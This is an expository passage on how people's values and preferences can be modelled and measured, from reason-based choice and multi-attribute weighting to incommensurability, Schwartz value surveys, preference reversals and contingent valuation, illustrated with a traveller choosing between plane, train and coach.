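They also show that adding a single hypothesis can give the model empirical content. If at most three properties can be salient at once, an agent can sort options into at most 2³ = 8 groups, because each option either has or lacks each property. Someone who ranked nine options with no ties would therefore refute the model combined with this hypothesis. This is a very weak test, since no ranking of Ana's three tickets could fail it.

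A hypothesis about triggers is more useful. Suppose a researcher predicts, before seeing any bookings, that emissions are salient to forgetful Ana exactly when the page displays them. Ana should then prefer the train whenever the page shows emissions and the plane whenever it doesn't. If she flies even though the page showed them, at least one of the researcher's assumptions is wrong.

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, add a rule that makes this kind of prediction harder to evade. A modeller can claim that different properties are salient in two situations only by pointing to a difference between the situations themselves. Their character Chocoholic Coco takes any piece of fruit when there is no chocolate around. When the basket contains a chocolate-covered pear, the smell makes him hungry and he takes one of the largest pieces. The modeller is allowed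 to say that size has become salient to him, because the pear's presence is a difference that anyone can check. Dietrich and List also warn against including every logically possible property in the model, since that would make it too easy to fit.

In *Dietrich and List on reasons*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (not the psychologist Schwartz) thinks the model is largely a "rebranded" version of an older one, multi-attribute utility theory, that also lets the relevant properties vary. He is happy with the older theory, but objects that Dietrich and List never explain what makes a property one of the selected ones. Suppose you prefer coffee to peppermint tea for its taste, and the coffee comes in a red cup and the tea in a blue one. A model in which you care only about the colour of the cup predicts the same preference.

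Swapping the cups would show which model is wrong, so the problem is worst when there are few choices to observe or when two properties always occur together. Schwarz suggests that Dietrich and List could define the selected properties as the agent's reasons for her preference. But then the model could no longer explain what a reason is, and it would be unclear why attention should have anything to do with reasons.

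Schwarz also points out that people give reasons that don't belong in the model. If you carry an umbrella because it is raining, rain is your reason, but you care about staying dry, not about rain for its own sake. Ana might say she is flying because the meeting starts at noon. If an assessor's list already included her reasons for wanting to attend, adding "gets there before noon" could count the same concern twice.

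### Adding up scores

Dietrich and List's basic model has properties that an option either has or lacks, so it doesn't distinguish 20 kg of CO2 from 25 kg unless the modeller draws a line between them. Multi-attribute utility theory handles amounts. The modeller scores each option on each attribute, multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, writes the total value of option *a* as

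v(a) = k₁v₁(a) + k₂v₂(a) + … + kₙvₙ(a)

where vᵢ(a) is the option's score on attribute *i* and kᵢ is that attribute's weight. Adding up in this way assumes that the attributes contribute independently. If Ana's answer to "how bad is an extra hour?" is "it depends whether I get a desk", the simple sum will misrepresent her.

Suppose Ana gives time a weight of 0.30, cost 0.25 and nature 0.45. A common way to score the options is to give the best one present a 1 on each attribute and the worst one a 0, with the others in proportion. When she is choosing between the plane and the train, this gives:

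| Attribute | Weight | Plane | Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.30 | 1 | 0 |
| Cost | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| Nature | 0.45 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **0.55** | **0.45** |

The plane wins. Now the coach company opens its service, and Ana keeps the same weights.

| Attribute | Weight | Plane | Train | Coach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.30 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Cost | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0 | 1 |
| Nature | 0.45 | 0 | 1 | 0.96 |
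| **Total** | | **0.48** | **0.60** | **0.68** |

The coach comes first, and the train now beats the plane, although neither of those two has changed. The train's 8 hours used to be the worst time and is now halfway between the best and the worst, while the plane's £60 is no longer the lowest price.

The same weights describe different attitudes in the two tables. The weight of 0.30 for time originally covered a difference of 6 hours, and now it covers 12. Dividing each weight by its range gives the rate at which Ana would exchange one thing for another.

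| | Plane and train | With the coach |
|---|---|---|
| Range of times (weight 0.30) | 6 hours | 12 hours |
| Range of prices (weight 0.25) | £50 | £70 |
| Range of emissions (weight 0.45) | 130 kg | 130 kg |
| Implied value of an hour | £10 | £7 |
| Implied value of a kilogram of CO2 | £0.69 | £0.97 |

If Ana's attitudes stay the same, her weights have to change. Multiplying each weight by the ratio of its new range to its old one, then rescaling the weights to add up to 1, gives about 0.43 for time, 0.25 for cost and 0.32 for nature. The totals become 0.61 for the plane, 0.56 for the coach and 0.54 for the train, so the plane again ranks above the train. Her weight for nature has fallen from 0.45 to 0.32, although she would pay as much as before to avoid a kilogram of emissions, so a stated weight can be interpreted only together with the range it applies to.

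People can have genuine preferences that depend on what else is available. Dietrich and List's 2016 model includes *relational* properties, such as being the cheapest yoghurt on display. Ana might enjoy getting the cheapest ticket, so the plane would lose some of its appeal when the cheaper coach became available. A modeller who believes this should include being the cheapest as an attribute and check it against her choices. But the reversal in the tables above comes from the scoring method, and it would occur even if Ana had no such preference.

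### Importance and weight

Asking people for new weights whenever the range changes may not fully solve the problem. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) reports that when the ranges were varied, people changed their weights by less than the theory requires. The study measured this with an index that is 0 for no adjustment and 1 for full adjustment. Monat lists the results as running from 0.17 to 0.75, with an average of 0.34.

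How much weights respond to the range depends heavily on how the question is worded. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared three methods and found that weights hardly responded when people stated how important each attribute was. According to Monat, the index was 0.12 for that method, 0.62 for *swing weighting*, and between 0.63 and 0.78 when people made explicit trade-offs. In swing weighting, people judge how much it matters to move from the worst option to the best on each attribute.

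One explanation is that when people rate an attribute's importance, they report their general attitude to it and not the specific trade-offs they would make. Stewart and Ely suggested this after finding weak adjustment in a study of pollution control. If so, when Ana says that nature matters a great deal, she may be accurately reporting its priority among her values, but it would be a mistake to use her answer as a weight in the formula.

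Monat shows how weights that aren't fully adjusted for the ranges of the attributes can lead to a bad decision. A car buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The buyer is choosing between an Accord at $16,100, a Saturn at $16,000 and a Cavalier at $15,900. The Accord is the best of the three on everything but price. But each attribute is scored from 0 for the worst of the three cars to 10 for the best, so the Cavalier gets 10 points for being $200 cheaper than the Accord, and it wins with 7.0. The Saturn gets 4.1 and the Accord 3.0 (Monat prints 0.3, apparently a slip). Fully adjusting the weights for the ranges cuts the weight on price to 0.179, and the Accord wins easily. With the partial adjustment typical of swing weighting, an index of 0.62, the weight on price is still 0.507, and the Cavalier beats the Accord by 5.07 to 4.94.

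British government guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), tells analysts never to derive weights from importance alone. In its example, which is also about choosing a car, safety is very important to a family but should have a low weight if all the shortlisted cars are about equally safe, because it doesn't help to choose between them. The guide recommends swing weighting, in which a group gives 100 to the criterion with the most significant gap between best and worst, then rates the other gaps against it. Afterwards, analysts vary the weights to see whether the ranking holds. Ana's first result is fragile by this test, since raising nature's weight from 0.45 to anything above 0.50 would put the train ahead of the plane.

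Monat prefers to change the scales and leave people's importance weights as they are. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) calls a scale *local* if the options being compared set its limits and *global* if its limits don't depend on those options. Monat would have the decision-maker choose the limits, using the best and worst values from their experience, aspirations or imagination.

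Suppose Ana's global scales run from 0 to 20 hours, £0 to £200 and 0 to 200 kg. With her original weights, the train scores 0.70, the coach 0.68 and the plane 0.56, and removing the coach no longer changes the other two scores. But if Ana has long-haul flights in mind, her emissions scale might run to 1,000 kg. The plane would then score 0.83 and the other two about 0.73 each. The plane would rank first even though her weights and the tickets are the same, because the top of the emissions scale depends on the worst flight she considers. Global scales make an assessment more stable, but someone still has to check that the limits match the ones Ana had in mind when she gave her weights.

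### When there is no exchange rate

All these sums let a good score on one attribute make up for a bad score on another. Some philosophers think certain values can't be traded off this way because they share no common scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls two options incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good.

The main argument that such options exist is the *small-improvement argument*. In an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, someone can have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly better legal career, say with a little more pay, would be better than the musical one. It doesn't seem to be, so the two careers are not equally good.

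Philosophers have made the same argument about preferences since the 1950s. In 1958 R. Duncan Luce credited a version of it to Howard Raiffa. Suppose Ana can't rank the plane against the train. If she were indifferent, taking £5 off the air fare should make her prefer the plane. If she still can't rank them, her ordering is incomplete. No single set of weights can represent this, because either one option has a higher total, or the totals are equal and the £5 discount makes the plane's total higher.

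A model can allow for gaps by giving Ana a range of exchange rates. Suppose she still counts an hour as £15, but can only say that a kilogram of CO2 counts as between £0.80 and £1.40. She prefers one option to another only if it has the lower total cost at every rate in that range.

| | Total at £0.80 per kg | Total at £1.40 per kg |
|---|---|---|
| Plane | £210 | £300 |
| Train | £246 | £258 |
| Coach | £270 | £285 |
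| Plane, £5 cheaper | £205 | £295 |
| Plane, £50 cheaper | £160 | £250 |

She prefers the train to the coach, but she can't rank the plane against either. The £5 discount doesn't change that, but a £50 discount makes her prefer the plane to both. A value can also affect her preferences in a way the earlier sums left out, by creating an order between two options that had none. If her concern for nature rose so that her range ran from £1.20 to £1.80, she would prefer the train to the plane at every rate in that range.

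Dietrich and List's model also allows gaps in an agent's preference ordering. If her weighing relation doesn't rank {quick, cheap} against {low-emission}, she will have no preference between options with those salient properties.

### What the gaps might be

Philosophers disagree about why people can't rank some options. The simplest explanation is that the options do have a ranking, but the person doesn't know enough to work it out. Others blame vagueness. "Better than" may have borderline cases, just as "bald" does, and counting hairs doesn't settle whether a borderline man is bald. John Broome argues that vagueness explains all the supposed cases of incommensurability, but his argument relies on a principle that many philosophers reject. In *The small improvement argument*, Espinoza (2008) claims only that the small improvement argument can't distinguish truly incomparable options from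 those whose ranking is indeterminate.

Raz thinks some incommensurability is real, and that recognising it can be part of having a value. He gives the example of offering someone a large sum to leave their spouse for a month, which would make many people indignant. He holds that refusing to compare companionship with money is part of what makes a person capable of that kind of companionship. He doesn't conclude that companionship is worth more than money, since anyone who chose the money would then be acting against reason. If he is right, an assessor who keeps pressing for a price, and records a refusal as missing data, has misunderstood what the person values. Ruth Chang objects that Raz's account makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person has joined.

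Chang thinks many of these options are comparable, but in a fourth way besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being *on a par*. She compares Mozart with Michelangelo for creativity. Neither seems more creative, and their fields are too different for them to be exactly equal. She then imagines a series of sculptors, starting with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before. The last is clearly less creative than Mozart, so those two are comparable. Chang thinks a small difference in creativity can't make a comparable pair incomparable, though critics dispute this. If she is right, working back up the series shows that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too.

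What an assessor should do next depends on why Ana is uncertain. Better information about the tickets could resolve her uncertainty if she is ignorant, but it may not help if her standards are vague or the options are on a par. Her range of rates would look the same in all three cases. Regret isn't a reliable sign of incommensurability either. As James Griffin observes, someone who clearly prefers two scoops of vanilla to one of chocolate can still feel the loss of the chocolate.

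### Choosing anyway

People can choose an option without ranking it first, so a choice doesn't imply a preference in the sense used here, a total evaluation. Raz's student can pick a career and Ana can buy a ticket without having such a preference. Ana may simply have to be at the meeting. On the theory of choice that Amartya Sen calls *maximization*, an agent needs only to pick an option that is not worse than any alternative, and Raz accepts that reason can permit either choice. The stricter theory, *optimization*, requires an option at least as good as all the others, and it would leave Ana with no justified choice between the plane and the train.

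A problem with the permissive theory is that an agent can make a series of choices that each look permissible and end up paying to return to where she started. Suppose someone chooses a musical career over a legal one. Later she may switch to a slightly worse legal career, since she can't rank it against her musical one, and later still to a slightly worse musical career than her first. She would then pay a small sum to get her original musical career back.

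Some philosophers reply that a career needs commitment, so the reasons for choosing one are also reasons not to keep switching. Broome thinks that choosing law over music commits a person to choosing law over any worse musical career. The person may change her mind, but only by disowning her earlier decision. Chang holds that when options are on a par, a person can create a reason to prefer one of them by committing herself to it.

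If Chang is right, some choices produce preferences instead of revealing them. Suppose the plane and the train are on a par for Ana, and she takes the train and resolves to be someone who travels by rail. An assessor who used that first trip to estimate how much she cared about emissions before she chose would be mistaken, even if she never flew again.

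## Measuring how strongly a person holds a value

Ana says protecting nature matters a great deal to her, but most people say something similar about most values. Psychologists have designed several questionnaires that measure finer differences.

### What the respondent does

The Rokeach Value Survey consists of two lists of 18 values each. One contains life goals, such as freedom and a world at peace, and the other contains ways of behaving, such as honesty and courage. The respondent ranks the values within each list by importance, without ties.

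In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz describes two questionnaires that use ratings. The Schwartz Value Survey has 56 or 57 items, such as "equality (equal opportunity for all)". Respondents rate each item as a guiding principle in their life, from 0 (not important) through 3 (important) to 7 (of supreme importance). A rating of −1 means the item is opposed to their values. A respondent's score for a value is their average rating of the items that belong to it.

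Rating abstract words didn't work as well with adolescents and people with less schooling, so Schwartz developed the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Each item describes a person by what they want, for example "It is important to him to be rich." The respondent rates how similar this person is to them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). The items never mention values as such. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022) explain in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* that this suits people who may never have put their values into words. In the latest, 57-item version, Ana would rate three items about people who care about the natural environment.

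### Ranking or rating

Rokeach preferred rankings because they force people to distinguish between values they regard as similar. Someone who would rate honesty, courage and self-control as equally important has to put one of them first. But if the person does care about all three equally, the order is arbitrary. Rankings also don't show how much more a person cares about one value than another, or whether one person cares more about every value than someone else does.

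In *Rankings, ratings, and the measurement of values*, Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996) had the same people both rank and rate 42 values, and the ratings had better predictive validity. This counts against the assumption that forcing people to choose between values must produce better data, though one experiment doesn't settle the question for every list of values.

In a newer method, people choose among a few values at a time instead of ranking a long list. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, showed people 21 sets of five values and had them pick the most and least important in each set. Each value appeared five times, and each pair of values appeared together once. A value's score depends on how often the person picked it as most important and how often as least important.

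### Subtracting the average

Some people give high ratings to everything. Researchers usually deal with this by *centring*, which means subtracting a person's average rating from each of their ratings. Suppose two people rate just two values on the six-point scale:

| | Benevolence | Power | Average | Benevolence, centred | Power, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 6 | 5 | 5.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
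| Second person | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |

The first person scores higher on benevolence than the second before centring, but lower after it. Schwartz favours centring because he thinks behaviour depends on trade-offs between values. If helping a friend means giving up some status, the second person's priorities more clearly favour helping.

Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, argue that centring can throw away information. The first person may have a habit of agreeing with everything, or their life may be guided by values more than most people's. Nobody can tell which from the ratings alone. In the second case, they do care more about benevolence than the second person, and centring hides this. A lot of information is at stake, since a single component that almost exactly matched people's average ratings accounted for 27% to 46%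 of the variation in five samples.

Centring also makes values look more opposed. With two values, one centred score is always the negative of the other, so their correlation across people is −1 however people rate them. With ten values that vary equally, the average correlation between centred scores must be −1/9 (about −0.11). Borg and Bardi give an example from a review of 60 studies, in which the correlation between valuing power and having an agreeable personality was −0.57 with centred ratings and −0.25 with raw ones.

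Centred scores also measure relative importance only indirectly. Bilsky, Gollan and colleagues point out in *On the relative importance of personal values* that people rated each value separately in the questionnaires behind Schwartz's theory, and researchers compared the ratings afterwards.

### A circle of values

Schwartz's theory arranges ten values in a circle: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. Universalism covers concern for all people and for nature, while benevolence covers concern for people one knows personally. A person can often pursue neighbouring values with the same action, but values on opposite sides of the circle conflict. For example, seeking success for oneself tends to get in the way of helping others, and seeking novelty tends to undermine old customs.

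Researchers test this by calculating how strongly people's scores on each pair of values correlate. They then plot the values on a map, placing those with higher correlations closer together. If the theory is right, the values should form a circle in the predicted order. Researchers can also use the map to check *construct validity*, or how well a measure captures the concept it is named after. If answers about protecting nature were positively correlated with answers about getting rich, the questions would probably be measuring something else.

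Schwartz and Cieciuch analysed answers from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, using 32 language versions. The map for all the groups combined had every value in the predicted place. The separate maps for all 49 groups matched the combined map on its first dimension, and 40 matched it on the second, with clear mismatches in Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines. The match on the second dimension tended to be worse in less developed countries.

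This is strong evidence that the pattern is widespread, but most of the samples consisted of people the local researchers could easily recruit. The theory had also changed since 2012, when it placed universalism beside self-direction. The 2022 version places benevolence there, where it had already appeared in about half of the earlier portrait samples. The perfect match may therefore partly result from adjusting the theory to fit earlier data.

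Schwartz and Cieciuch drew their maps from centred scores, but centring doesn't explain the circle well. It lowers correlations in general, which wouldn't determine which values end up opposite each other, and Borg and Bardi also found the circle in raw ratings. A map of differences *between* people doesn't prove that anyone feels a conflict between opposing values, but later studies also found the pattern within individual adults.

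### From ten values to nineteen

Schwartz compares the circle of values to the colour spectrum, where people can draw the boundaries in different places. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divides it into 19 narrower values, partly because the broad ones concealed differences. For example, the original theory counted valuing a stable society and valuing one's own safety both as security. In Italy, Spain and Germany, people who valued a stable society were more likely to think that immigration had bad consequences, but valuing one's own safety made no difference.

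The change matters for Ana because it split universalism into three values: tolerance, concern for equality and justice, and protecting nature. Someone who scores 6, 6 and 3 on these has the same average as someone who scores 4, 5 and 6. A researcher with only the broad score would treat the two as equally concerned about nature.

The other reason was reliability. Broad values need varied questions, and people's answers to varied questions don't go together very well. Researchers often measure this with Cronbach's alpha. For three questions whose answers have an average correlation of *r*, and vary equally,

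α = 3*r* / (1 + 2*r*)

The 19 values had an average alpha of 0.70, which corresponds to an *r* of about 0.44. Humility had the lowest average, 0.47, and reached the modest standard of 0.60 in only four of the 49 groups. But a high alpha shows only that the answers are consistent with each other, and three rewordings of one question would produce that without covering much of the value.

### Flattering answers

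People tend to think they ought to have values, which is why the portrait questionnaire offers four degrees of similarity and only two of dissimilarity. Centring corrects for someone who exaggerates every value equally, but not for someone who exaggerates only one. Suppose Ana rates ten values and adds two points to her rating for nature because she wants to seem green. Her average goes up by only 0.2, so her centred score for nature is still 1.8 points too high. Forced choices don't prevent such exaggeration, since she can pick nature every time.

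To detect flattering answers, a researcher could compare answers given anonymously with answers given under people's own names, or ask Ana's friends to describe her values. Correcting for them is riskier. Borg and Bardi cite a study by He and van de Vijver, who advised against adjusting scores for response styles because these overlap with personality and values. For example, people who value conformity may be especially likely to give socially approved answers, so a correction could remove some of what the researcher is trying to measure along with the flattery.

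### Different readings of the same word

Keith Gibbins and Iain Walker criticized Rokeach's survey because people who rank the same word may mean different things by it. Such differences in meaning can show up on the map. The Schwartz Value Survey has an item about being healthy, which the theory originally counted as security. In 45% of 255 samples, the item appeared in a region far from security, and Schwartz and colleagues concluded that its meaning varies considerably between cultures. Some of those displacements could be due to chance, since a single item's position is less certain than a whole value's.

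Schwartz and Cieciuch had a similar problem with achievement, control over people and control over resources, which were clearly distinct in only about half of their groups. They suggest that people who face scarcity have less use for fine distinctions between kinds of self-interest. But some of the questions were also nearly synonymous, such as those about having ambitions and being successful. The model fitted every group once they allowed for overlaps of this kind, but they chose which overlaps to allow after seeing where the model had failed.

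A map can't show every difference in what people mean. If Ana thinks of hedgerows and her neighbour thinks of the climate, both may still give high ratings on all three questions about nature.

### Comparing countries

Researchers use a simple model of how a value produces an answer:

answer = intercept + loading × strength of the value + error

A question's loading is how much the answer rises when the value is one unit stronger. Its intercept depends on how easy the question is to agree with. Equivalence between countries has three levels. At the *configural* level, the same questions measure the same values. At the *metric* level, the loadings are also equal, and at the *scalar* level, the intercepts are too.

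Suppose people in two countries care equally about nature, with a strength of 3, and the loading is 1 in both. The intercept is 1 in the first country and 1.6 in the second, perhaps because the translation sounds less demanding. The average answers are then 4 and 4.6, so people in the second country seem to care more about nature, even though they don't. Within each country, people who care more still give higher answers, so researchers can compare how the value correlates with other things.

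Across the 49 groups, metric equivalence held for most values, and nearly held for achievement and power after adjustments. Scalar equivalence failed for every value. For the values that include protecting nature, assuming equal intercepts reduced a standard index of fit from 0.947 to 0.877, when the largest acceptable fall was 0.01. Ranking countries by how much they value nature would therefore be unreliable. The 21-item version in the European Social Survey has the same weakness. It also separates only seven of the ten values, according to *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* (Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues, 2014).

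Schwartz and Cieciuch think that metric equivalence is enough to compare the *order* of values across countries. This seems too generous, because nature would move up a country's order if only the nature questions were worded more mildly in translation. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (2025) reports that respondents in China put the safety and stability of society first, which ranked seventh in the typical results for the 49 groups. The difference may well be real, but the same result could occur if the questions about safety and stability were easier to agree with in Chinese.

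### The same person two years later

Lake and colleagues measured the values of 2,875 Australian adults in 2017 and again in 2019. The average correlation between the two scores for a value was 0.55, so someone who scored higher than about 84% of people on a value in 2017 would typically score higher than about 71% in 2019. Scores for protecting nature were more stable than those for most values, with a correlation of 0.67.

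A low correlation can come from real change or from imprecise measurement. If the scores had a reliability of 0.70 on both occasions, for example, an observed correlation of 0.55 would imply a true correlation of about 0.79 (0.55/0.70). Personality traits had a higher average correlation, 0.75, but Lake and colleagues measured them with a different type of question, so the gap may not mean that traits are more stable than values.

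They also found that stability usually depended on how important the value was to the person. For the value of controlling wealth and resources, the correlation was 0.57 overall, but 0.25 around the 20th percentile of importance and 0.92 around the 80th. An old score may therefore be a good guide to a person's strongest values but of little use for the rest.

Benevolence and security didn't follow this pattern, and Lake and colleagues suggest that social norms make people act on these values however much they personally care about them. Another possible explanation is that these were the most popular values in the sample, so their scores may have bunched together at one end of the scale, making their strongest supporters hard to tell apart. The study also lost most of its original 7,453 participants, and those who stayed were older and cared less about novelty and pleasure.

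### Values without reasons

Scores can change much faster than this. *Values as truisms* (Maio and Olson, 1998) proposed that many values are beliefs that nearly everyone shares and hardly anyone questions, so people have few arguments for them. In the first experiment, analysing the reasons for particular values changed how people regarded those values. In the second, this happened only when the experimenters had not supplied supporting arguments, which suggests that people changed their views because they lacked reasons for them. *The vulnerability of values to attack* (Bernard, Maio and Olson, 2003) found that people who had first built a defence of equality were less persuaded by a message attacking it.

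A person can hold a value without having reasons ready for it. Someone may have been honest all their life without ever needing an argument for honesty. But without ready reasons, their score depends on what they were doing just before the questionnaire. A researcher can check for this by asking a randomly chosen half of the respondents to write down their reasons first. If the two halves' scores differ, the choice between them depends on how the researcher defines a value. Watson defines values as what a person would defend on calm reflection, which favours the scores from the half who wrote down reasons. Someone who wants to know which goals guide Ana's ordinary bookings might prefer the scores from the other half.

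### Groups and individuals

Despite these problems, the scores measure something beyond noise and flattery. The circle appears both when people rate abstract words and when they compare themselves with portraits, so it doesn't depend on one type of question. It also predicts how values relate to other facts about people. Among about 35,000 people in 20 countries, age had its highest correlation with tradition (0.33) and its lowest with stimulation (−0.37), on the far side of the circle. The correlations fell steadily in both directions around the circle from tradition to stimulation, with one small exception. Random answers wouldn't produce this pattern, and flattery would do so only if the way people flattered themselves varied with age in the same pattern.

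These results are averages over many people, and a score for one person is much less precise. Suppose Ana answers 5 to all three questions about nature, in a population where scores have a standard deviation of 1 and a reliability of 0.70. The standard error of her score is √(1 − 0.70), or about 0.55, so the 95% margin of error is about 1.1 points either way. Her true score could be anywhere from "moderately like me" to the top of the scale. The average for 1,000 travellers would have a standard error of about 0.03.

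Twelve equally good questions would reduce Ana's margin to about 0.6. But even a perfectly precise score would be in points on a six-point scale, and none of the questions asks how many pounds or hours she would give up to avoid a kilogram of CO2.

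## Measuring what a person prefers

To learn how a value affects Ana's preferences, an assessor has to measure the preferences as well as the value. Asking her which ticket she prefers gives a *stated preference*. Inferring her preference from the ticket she buys gives a *revealed preference*.

Ana can state any preference for free, but buying a ticket costs her money. However, she can buy only what is on sale, so her bookings can't show whether she would take a 4-hour, £70 train that doesn't run yet. Researchers often use hypothetical choices instead, such as "which of these two tickets would you take?" These resemble purchases, but they count as stated preferences because nobody has to make the journey.

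### What a purchase leaves out

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, with no reference to mental states. The idea was highly influential, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely not adopted so strict a definition. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) distinguishes the claim that economists should use only choices as evidence from the stronger claim that preferences are nothing more than patterns in choices.

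The bolder claim, that preferences are choices, faces two standard objections. The first is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. If Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because he thinks it is avocado, he has not shown a preference for wasabi. The second is again circularity, since a preference can't explain a choice if it is the same thing as that choice. Defenders reply that choices are the main evidence economists have, and that equating preferences with choices removes a risky inference. Beck answers that a safer inference is of little use to someone who wants an explanation, as anyone assessing the impact of values does.

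Even when Ana knows exactly what she is buying, her purchase doesn't show why she bought it. Amartya Sen made this point in his 1977 essay "Rational Fools". *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces a passage in which he complains that economists give a person one preference ordering and expect it to represent her interests, welfare, idea of what should be done and actual choices. He distinguishes sympathy from commitment. You act from sympathy if you try to stop torture because hearing about it makes you feel sick. Commitment means being ready to do something about it because you think it is wrong, even though it doesn't make you any worse off. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) describes the essay as a critique of the idea that real people decide by narrow economic rationality.

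Sen later added that a choice can depend on which other options are available. A polite guest may leave the last apple in the bowl but take one if there are two.

If Ana takes the train instead of flying, she may enjoy trains, she may think she ought not to fly, or she may have left the last seat on the plane for a colleague. Hausman defines a preference as a total evaluation, which takes duty and politeness into account, so she may have preferred the train in all three cases. But only the belief that she ought not to fly could have anything to do with protecting nature. An assessor could test whether she was being polite by checking whether she flies when there are two seats left.

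Some philosophers say that "the last seat" and "one of two seats" are different options, so Ana's choices are consistent after all. This is reasonable, but when an assessor describes the options in more detail, Ana faces the same choice less often, so her past choices are less useful for predicting her next one.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

If people had a settled ranking, it shouldn't matter how a researcher asked about it. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested this with pairs of bets that were worth about the same on average. One pair was:

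| | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 99% | $4 | $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% | $16 | $2 | $3.94 |

In the first experiment, 173 male students chose one bet from each pair. About an hour later, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. They chose the safer bet about half the time, but in 83% of those cases they asked a higher price for the long shot. The opposite reversal was rare. When they had chosen the long shot, they asked a higher price for the safer bet only 6% of the time.

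Careless answers can't explain such a lopsided result. Lichtenstein and Slovic modelled each student as having one true ranking and sometimes making slips, at different rates when choosing and when pricing. No set of rates fitted the data. The closest fit implied that the two kinds of reversal would be equally common, but they made up 42.5% and 3.1% of all responses. Indifference doesn't explain the result either, since the students rated their preferences as just as strong when they reversed them as when they didn't.

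Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people price a bet by starting from the prize and adjusting downwards, usually by too little. People have no such starting point when they choose between two bets. In a second experiment with 49 pairs of bets, larger prizes raised the prices people offered for the long shots but had no effect on their choices. Larger losses affected choices but not prices.

In that experiment, participants gave buying prices instead of selling prices, and the predicted reversals were less common. In the stricter third experiment, fourteen students received long individual instructions, reconsidered each answer twice and played for real money, under rules that made honest pricing their best strategy. Six still reversed their preference every time they had chosen the safer bet, and five did so sometimes.

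Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed an interview with one of these students. He had chosen the safer bet all three times, but he priced it at 400 points and the long shot at 550. Lichtenstein pointed out that he should therefore be willing to buy the long shot from her for 550 points, swap it for the safer bet, and sell her that bet for 401. He would then have neither bet and 149 fewer points, and she could repeat the trades. He saw the problem, but couldn't find an answer he wanted to change. He said he would still be happier playing the safer bet, and 399 points was not what the long shot was worth to him. Of the eleven students interviewed, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after hearing about this "money pump", and two refused to change anything.

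*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, by Lichtenstein and Slovic, found that experienced gamblers at a Las Vegas casino also reversed their preferences, including with bets that lose money on average.

The student in the interview gave the same ranking every time within each format, so his answers would have passed any consistency test that used only choices or only prices. Two assessors who each used a different format would have been equally confident in opposite rankings.

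### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Environmental benefits such as the survival of a species have no market price, so economists use *contingent valuation*, which means asking people what they would pay for them. The method's use became a legal question after the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, because courts needed a figure for the losses of people who cared about the Alaskan coast but would never visit it.

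William Desvousges and colleagues asked shoppers at malls in Georgia what they would pay to stop migrating waterfowl from dying in ponds of waste oil. The number of birds at stake differed between groups of shoppers.

| Birds saved | Average amount offered | Amount per bird |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | $78 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | 0.04 cents |

The average amount people offered to pay rose by a tenth when the number of birds was a hundred times larger. People may have been responding to the thought of a bird covered in oil, which is the same however many birds there are, or paying for the satisfaction of supporting a good cause. *Experimental Contingent Values for Reducing Environmental Damage from Oil Spills*, which comes from the same research, concludes that the method is not reliable enough for assessing damages of this kind.

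Supporters of the method blamed the questionnaire, which had also described the birds as much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the population. Shoppers may reasonably have taken all three to mean a small number. *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003) reports a far more elaborate survey, which asked a national sample of American households what they would pay to prevent another spill like the Exxon Valdez. Exxon funded the bird study, and the State of Alaska, which was seeking damages from Exxon, funded the survey.

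The US government also needed rules for such claims, and it appointed a panel that included two Nobel laureates. *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993) set out guidelines for surveys. The panel favoured in-person interviews and a yes-or-no vote on a stated price, with an explicit option not to answer. It also treated answers that did not vary with the size of the damage as a sign that a survey was unreliable.

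Better surveys can pass that test, but passing it may not mean much. With enough respondents, a rise from $80 to $88 would be statistically significant, even though the price per bird would fall by 99%. Some flattening is rational, since people have limited budgets and may care more about the first 2,000 birds than the next 2,000. But because of it, an assessor can't divide one answer by the number of birds to get the value of a bird.

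### Was there a preference to measure?

Slovic and other psychologists concluded from results like these that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it. People have some relevant feelings and beliefs, and the question affects which ones they use and how they combine them. If so, there may be no single correct ranking for the assessor to discover.

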